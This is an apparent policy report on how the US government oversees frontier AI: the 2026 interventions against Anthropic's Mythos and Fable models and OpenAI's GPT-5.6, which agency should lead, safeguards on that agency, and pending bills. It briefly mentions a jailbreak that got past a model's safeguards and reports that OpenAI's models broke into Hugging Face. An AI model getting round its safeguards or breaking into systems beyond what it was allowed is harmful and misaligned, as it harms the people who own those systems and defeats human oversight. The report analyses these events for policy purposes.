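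The committee's leaders are senior enough to move money and people, which analysts can't do. But they are very busy, and the act requires them to meet only once a quarter. At the faster pace in the illustration above, models would gain seven points between meetings. The committee is due to end on 31 December 2027, before many of the threats it studies are likely to arrive. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, recommends that governments prepare for a full range of possibilities, including AGI within five years. To do that, the Pentagon would have to assign someone to continue the committee's work after 2027.

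### Why urgent work crowds out distant threats

Davis, writing for a CIA research centre, says that when the intelligence agencies lost staff in the 1990s, strategic warning seemed to suffer much more than tactical warning. After September 2001, the agencies moved many more analysts to the search for specific plots. This was understandable, but it left even fewer people to ask what the next kind of threat might be.

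Leaders have a similar problem. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) observe that national security leaders rarely get to choose what to focus on, because they have to respond to events. In 2026 the same small group of officials had to deal with Mythos, Chinese distillation and the weaknesses in encryption. Neglecting any of these would have drawn complaints within days. A plan for 2029 is easier to neglect, because nobody is likely to complain this year if it is missing.

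Another difficulty is that officials can show what a defence cost, but rarely what it prevented. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that it is rarely possible to prove that a good forecast averted a disaster, and that an event that doesn't happen attracts no attention.

Grabo proposed freeing some analysts from daily reporting so they could study information from the past weeks and months in depth. From 1950 to 1975, a committee of American intelligence agencies met at least weekly to consider only warning, and for most of that time it had its own full-time staff. Davis would assign most of the work to ordinary units, where analysts have better contacts and more expertise, but keep some specialists outside them. For frontier AI, a small separate team seems better because the ordinary units have too few AI experts to handle even current problems. But the team would need regular access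 to developers' figures, or its work would soon be out of date.

### The cost of preparing for the wrong threat

Preparation can also be a mistake. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Satellite pictures in 1961 showed it had only a handful, but the fear of a "missile gap" had already helped speed up the American build-up. In 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Bush administration used that judgment to justify an invasion, and inspectors later found no stockpiles.

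In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually. They warn that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence could do harm by concentrating power in a few companies and governments. They would rather make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose an AI-enabled attack would cause $10 billion in damage and a defence costs $100 million. If the chance of the attack is 5%, the expected damage is $500 million, and the defence is worth buying if it prevents at least a fifth of that. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected damage is $50 million, and even a perfect defence costs more than that. Forecasters who missed the mathematics result by so much can't reliably tell a 5% chance from a 0.5%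 chance.

Agencies can reduce their reliance on prediction by choosing defences that are useful against several threats. Danzig (2011) argues in *Driving in the Dark* that predictions about national security will fail, so governments should prepare for that failure. The Hoover Institution similarly recommends reducing surprise and making the country more resilient. For example, better security for model weights would protect against Chinese spying today, even if AI never automates its own research. Hospitals that can restore their systems quickly are better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or an AI agent.

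Coercive measures, such as blocking a model's release or monitoring researchers, don't have this advantage. If the threat turns out to be imaginary, they will have done a lot of harm for no benefit. Agencies should therefore have much stronger evidence before using them than before asking a developer a question or holding an exercise. They could also set thresholds for scaling back. If progress on the Epoch index fell to half its recent pace for a year, for instance, they could reduce the monitoring and spend the money elsewhere.

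## Who should lead this work, and what should limit it?

Most proposals for who should lead the government's work on frontier AI favour an intelligence agency, a civilian testing centre, a new regulator created by law, or the companies with some government help. In practice, the White House and intelligence agencies have led since June 2026, when the administration forced one developer to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a wide release. It did so even though no law gives the government a general power to approve models.

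### Four possible leaders

#### An intelligence agency

The main argument for having the NSA lead this work is that it knows things a civilian tester can't. If a new model finds a flaw in a common router, the NSA may already know that foreign hackers are using it. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the agency's role under Executive Order 14409. The NSA has also avoided the steep cuts made at CISA, although the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leaders in 2025.

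The NSA also has mixed interests, because it may want to use a flaw that a developer wants to fix. Foreign customers might hesitate to buy a model that an American spy agency had handled first. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has asked what intelligence agencies would actually do in 30 days to make a model safer. The agencies could use the model to find and fix flaws in government systems, but CISA could do that too.

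Intelligence officials have gained more control since the order. In November the White House chose Clayton, who already ran the intelligence community and the Super Intelligence Force, to lead its cyber office while Kirsten Davies seeks Senate confirmation for the job (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

#### A civilian testing centre

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond welcomed the order but would have preferred that it build on CAISI, because a standards body is used to working in the open. Under Hammond's plan, CAISI would publish reports, with confidential annexes where necessary. The NSA would build a secret test and let developers submit models for testing through a portal. This would keep the test questions secret without putting a spy agency in charge. CAISI can also look at biology, which the order leaves out, and it already has agreements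 with developers.

However, CAISI is poorly equipped to lead. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. Ten attempts by Mythos at a simulated company network could cost up to $125,000. At that price, CAISI's whole budget would cover 80 such tests, with nothing left for staff. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

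Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could soften the centre's findings to please the AI industry, while others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more money. Putting the work in a civilian department doesn't by itself make it independent.

#### A regulator created by law

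The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license models. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looks at how such a regulator might work. It reviews seven systems of security rules in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The systems worked less well if they lacked capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance or a way to enforce it.

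The researchers rated government-enforced standards highest for security and compliance, but also as the heaviest burden on companies. They rated voluntary collaboration lowest for security and compliance, and as the lightest burden. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they concern protecting models from theft, not deciding which models are safe to release.

A law can still produce a weak regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal to make CAISI evaluations compulsory before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had three teams that each took 30 days to test a model, it could test about 36 models a year. If developers submitted 60, about 24 would be released untested.

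Agreeing on definitions can also take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents, but the institute says it is still not settled which incidents count.

#### Voluntary exchange

The Trump administration says it prefers to avoid "top-down" rules and work with industry. A voluntary system can start at once and change as quickly as the technology does. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that cutting the proposed review from 90 days to 30 would let developers take part without delaying releases. He also said the order was meant for big jumps in hacking ability, not for every new version of a model.

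Companies may have selfish reasons to volunteer. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that large developers could use a partnership with the White House to protect their position and keep out rivals. Voluntary promises are also hard to verify. The Associated Press reports that when Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September, the administration did not say how it would monitor them.

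The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The summer of 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

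Officials had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back, according to Axios reporting cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. One official said Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The immediate cause was apparently a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, which the government feared would let unapproved users reach Fable's hacking abilities.

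A jailbreak report is weak evidence by itself, because persistent testers find ways past most models' safeguards. Officials would need to know whether the jailbreak unlocked the model's full abilities, how easily others could repeat it, and how soon Anthropic could block it. They may have had good answers, but not from the order's classified tests, which the agencies had not had time to set up. Amazon's interests were mixed, since it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic but also develops competing models.

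According to Lawfare, the two models returned on 1 July. By then the government had also intervened with OpenAI. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

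| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the government did | Ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals | Asked the company to start with a small group |
| Legal basis | Export controls | None, because it was a request |
| Effect on the public | Customers lost a model they were using | Customers waited for a model they had not yet had |
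| How long it lasted | 19 days | 12 days |

Anthropic's case is evidence against relying on voluntary exchange alone. When the company refused, officials used a law designed to keep technology from foreigners. This cut off everyone, including American hospitals and banks, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. A regulator with the power to pause a public release could have let trusted defenders keep using the model.

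The case also shows that naming a lead agency may do little to determine which agency acts. The order gave the NSA authority to decide which models needed special handling, but the bureau that acted against Anthropic is part of the Commerce Department, which has only a consultative role in the testing under the order. CAISI had a testing agreement with Anthropic and could have tried to reproduce the jailbreak before the bureau acted, which might have taken only a few days.

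### Is this licensing without a law?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the government has created a licensing system. He accepts that no single step created one but argues that the steps together amount to one, because the government decides which standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. OpenAI could have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

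Conner also wrote the October article in Lawfare that makes this argument, so the two are not independent. But Transformer reached much the same conclusion soon after the June directive. It supported government oversight of dangerous models but called the directive "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The export controls do not literally contradict this, because the sentence covers only that section and Commerce relied on a different law. Conner, however, sees them as a stark contradiction of what the order promised. A developer who took the sentence as a promise that it could release models freely would have been badly misled.

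Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made permits compulsory without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. That may be one reason the administration relied on requests. A company can't easily challenge a request in court, especially after agreeing to it.

The administration had a serious reason to act. Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) argues that models like Mythos had crossed a threshold that no administration could ignore. If criminals had used Fable to break into hospitals, withdrawing the model afterwards would not have undone the damage. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it.

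"Licensing" therefore seems a fair description of how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, but not of the law. A licence normally comes with published conditions and a way to appeal, but these companies had to satisfy officials without either. Both restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so the burden was modest, but nothing in the arrangement would have stopped officials from keeping them in place much longer.

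### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The government's reasons are harder to trust because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon restricted using its Claude models for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that using the label this way was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. In August, Conner described the administration as still fighting for the designation in court.

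Some people therefore suspected that the June directive was a punishment, which the administration's allies denied. OpenAI's treatment doesn't settle the question. The government asked OpenAI to limit its model but ordered Anthropic to limit its own, which could be favouritism or could simply be because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic did not. Published criteria would let anyone check whether officials had applied the same test to both companies.

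The dispute also affects what companies are willing to report. A developer that finds a flaw in its safeguards needs to trust that officials will help fix it and won't use the report against the company in an unrelated dispute. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department that punished Anthropic also evaluates its models. Anthropic still told the government about the weaknesses in encryption later that year, so the relationship evidently survived, but a smaller company with fewer lawyers might not have reported them.

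### Britain and the allies

Britain divides the work differently. The AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on defending its networks, is part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. The institute concentrates on testing models, and the NCSC uses evidence from such tests, along with what it knows about attackers, to warn organisations.

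In March 2026, the NCSC reported that over 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model could finish the attack, and the NCSC noted that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites these findings as evidence that models were improving quickly but still had clear limits. Mythos appeared about a week after the NCSC's report, so some of those limits were soon out of date.

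The British arrangement has advantages over the American one because its institute is much better funded than CAISI and regularly publishes figures that outsiders can examine. The NCSC also shows that part of a spy agency can explain a threat in public. But the institute still depends largely on developers' cooperation, and none of the leading American companies needs Britain's permission to release a model in the United States. Copying the British design would improve American testing but would not settle who can stop a release.

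Britain and the United States share technical work on foreign models, such as their joint test of Kimi K3, but allies hear less about American models. Lawfare lists as an open question whether the August framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute might get a model only after American officials have finished with it, or not at all.

Allied governments also had no warning of the June directive. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries suddenly lost access and had no contractual remedy. A hospital system in Canada that was using Fable to check its software would have had to stop partway through. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the United States can withdraw within days, even from its allies.

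Few countries could solve this by training their own frontier models, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such work. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, sharing resources with neighbours and keeping open-weight models as a backup. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a government may come under pressure not to use them. An easy first step for the United States would be to warn allied cyber agencies before cutting off access to a model, as it would want them to warn it.

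### What safeguards could limit the lead agency?

#### Published criteria and deadlines

The government could publish which kinds of ability make a model a covered frontier model, who decides, and how a company can become a trusted partner, while keeping the test questions secret. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for public partner criteria would do part of this. A Stan article from September reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the whole framework published.

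The order also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, or for officials to approve partners. The Brennan Center adds that it's "anybody's guess" what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the agencies had finished testing or agreed with the developer on how to fix a problem.

A review deadline needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. If the developer can then release the model, a short-staffed agency loses its chance to influence the decision. If the developer has to wait, the agency can block a model by doing nothing. One compromise would be to allow release unless a named senior official takes responsibility for the delay by signing a written order that extends the review once, for a fixed period.

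#### Review by judges

Conner wants companies to be able to challenge any restriction in court, whichever power the government uses. This would change the law, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute under which judges normally review agencies' actions. A company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution.

Courts can review restrictions based on secret evidence, because judges already read classified documents privately in some cases. Speed is the bigger problem, since the June restrictions lasted 19 days and an ordinary lawsuit would barely have started by then. A useful law would require a judge to hear the case within days. It could let the restriction stay in force until the hearing, because a model that turns out to be dangerous is hard to take back.

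#### Reports to Congress

A report to Congress could state which model the government restricted, on what evidence, under which power and for how long. The intelligence committees could receive the classified parts. The reporting requirement should also cover requests, because the government limited GPT-5.6 through a request and reportedly paused encryption research the same way.

Conner also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can generally reverse an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president may veto. A restriction that expires after, say, 30 days unless Congress extends it would be a stronger limit. It would not have shortened either of the summer's interventions, but it would stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by default.

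#### Limits on using developers' information

An agency that tests a model may learn how its developer trained it, what it can do and who its customers are. The order requires agencies to protect this information, but the detailed terms are secret. A law could also restrict agencies to using a test copy only for testing. The NSA would then need a separate contract before it used the model against foreign networks, so a developer could agree to a safety test without agreeing to supply a spy agency.

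Customers' conversations need protection too. An agency that cannot lawfully collect Americans' messages should not be able to get them by asking a company to volunteer them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a partial model. It lets the government use the cyber threat information companies share only for certain purposes, and generally stops agencies from using it to regulate companies' lawful activities.

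Commercial and political favouritism is harder to prevent. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. Officials might also delay one company's model while approving one from a rival company in which the president's family had invested. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened. An inspector general could check the access logs that the August framework reportedly requires, along with the list of trusted partners, and report any pattern of favouritism to Congress.

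### Where the bills and disclosure requests stand

By early December 2026 Congress had several proposals before it but had passed none of them.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI bill | Obernolte | Put CAISI into law and authorise its funding | House Science Committee approved it on 25 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House members | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Sponsors unveiled it in July |
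| Senate draft | Senate negotiators | Create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws | In negotiation in September |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Use independent organisations to verify models and let the government block dangerous ones | New version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Introduced around the start of December |
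| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Put government evaluators inside companies and let the commerce secretary block releases | Discussion draft |

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers the committee vote on CAISI. The title of Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) suggests that the kill-switch bill was a response to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. The original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would have set uniform national rules on audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte sponsored the original but is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

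The last three bills in the table would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR comes closest to writing the administration's current practice into law. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before a company's own staff used them, so they would cover the unreleased models agencies find hardest to see. Under the act, CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee the work, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

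The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect. If the best models kept gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch index, their recent pace, they would gain 21 points in that time. Only one Republican backs the draft so far. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills in the next one, which Democrats will control.

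Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has set out six principles for a law in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Her party's gains may give these principles more weight in January.

Requests for information have achieved little. In August the White House would not say who had seen its testing framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Several senators wrote to ask for details, and members of Congress also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Protect Democracy's lawsuit, reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026), produced 132 pages within two weeks. The pages revealed very little, according to *Secret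 US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). At the end of October the White House cyber office, which Clayton now runs, withheld the framework itself.
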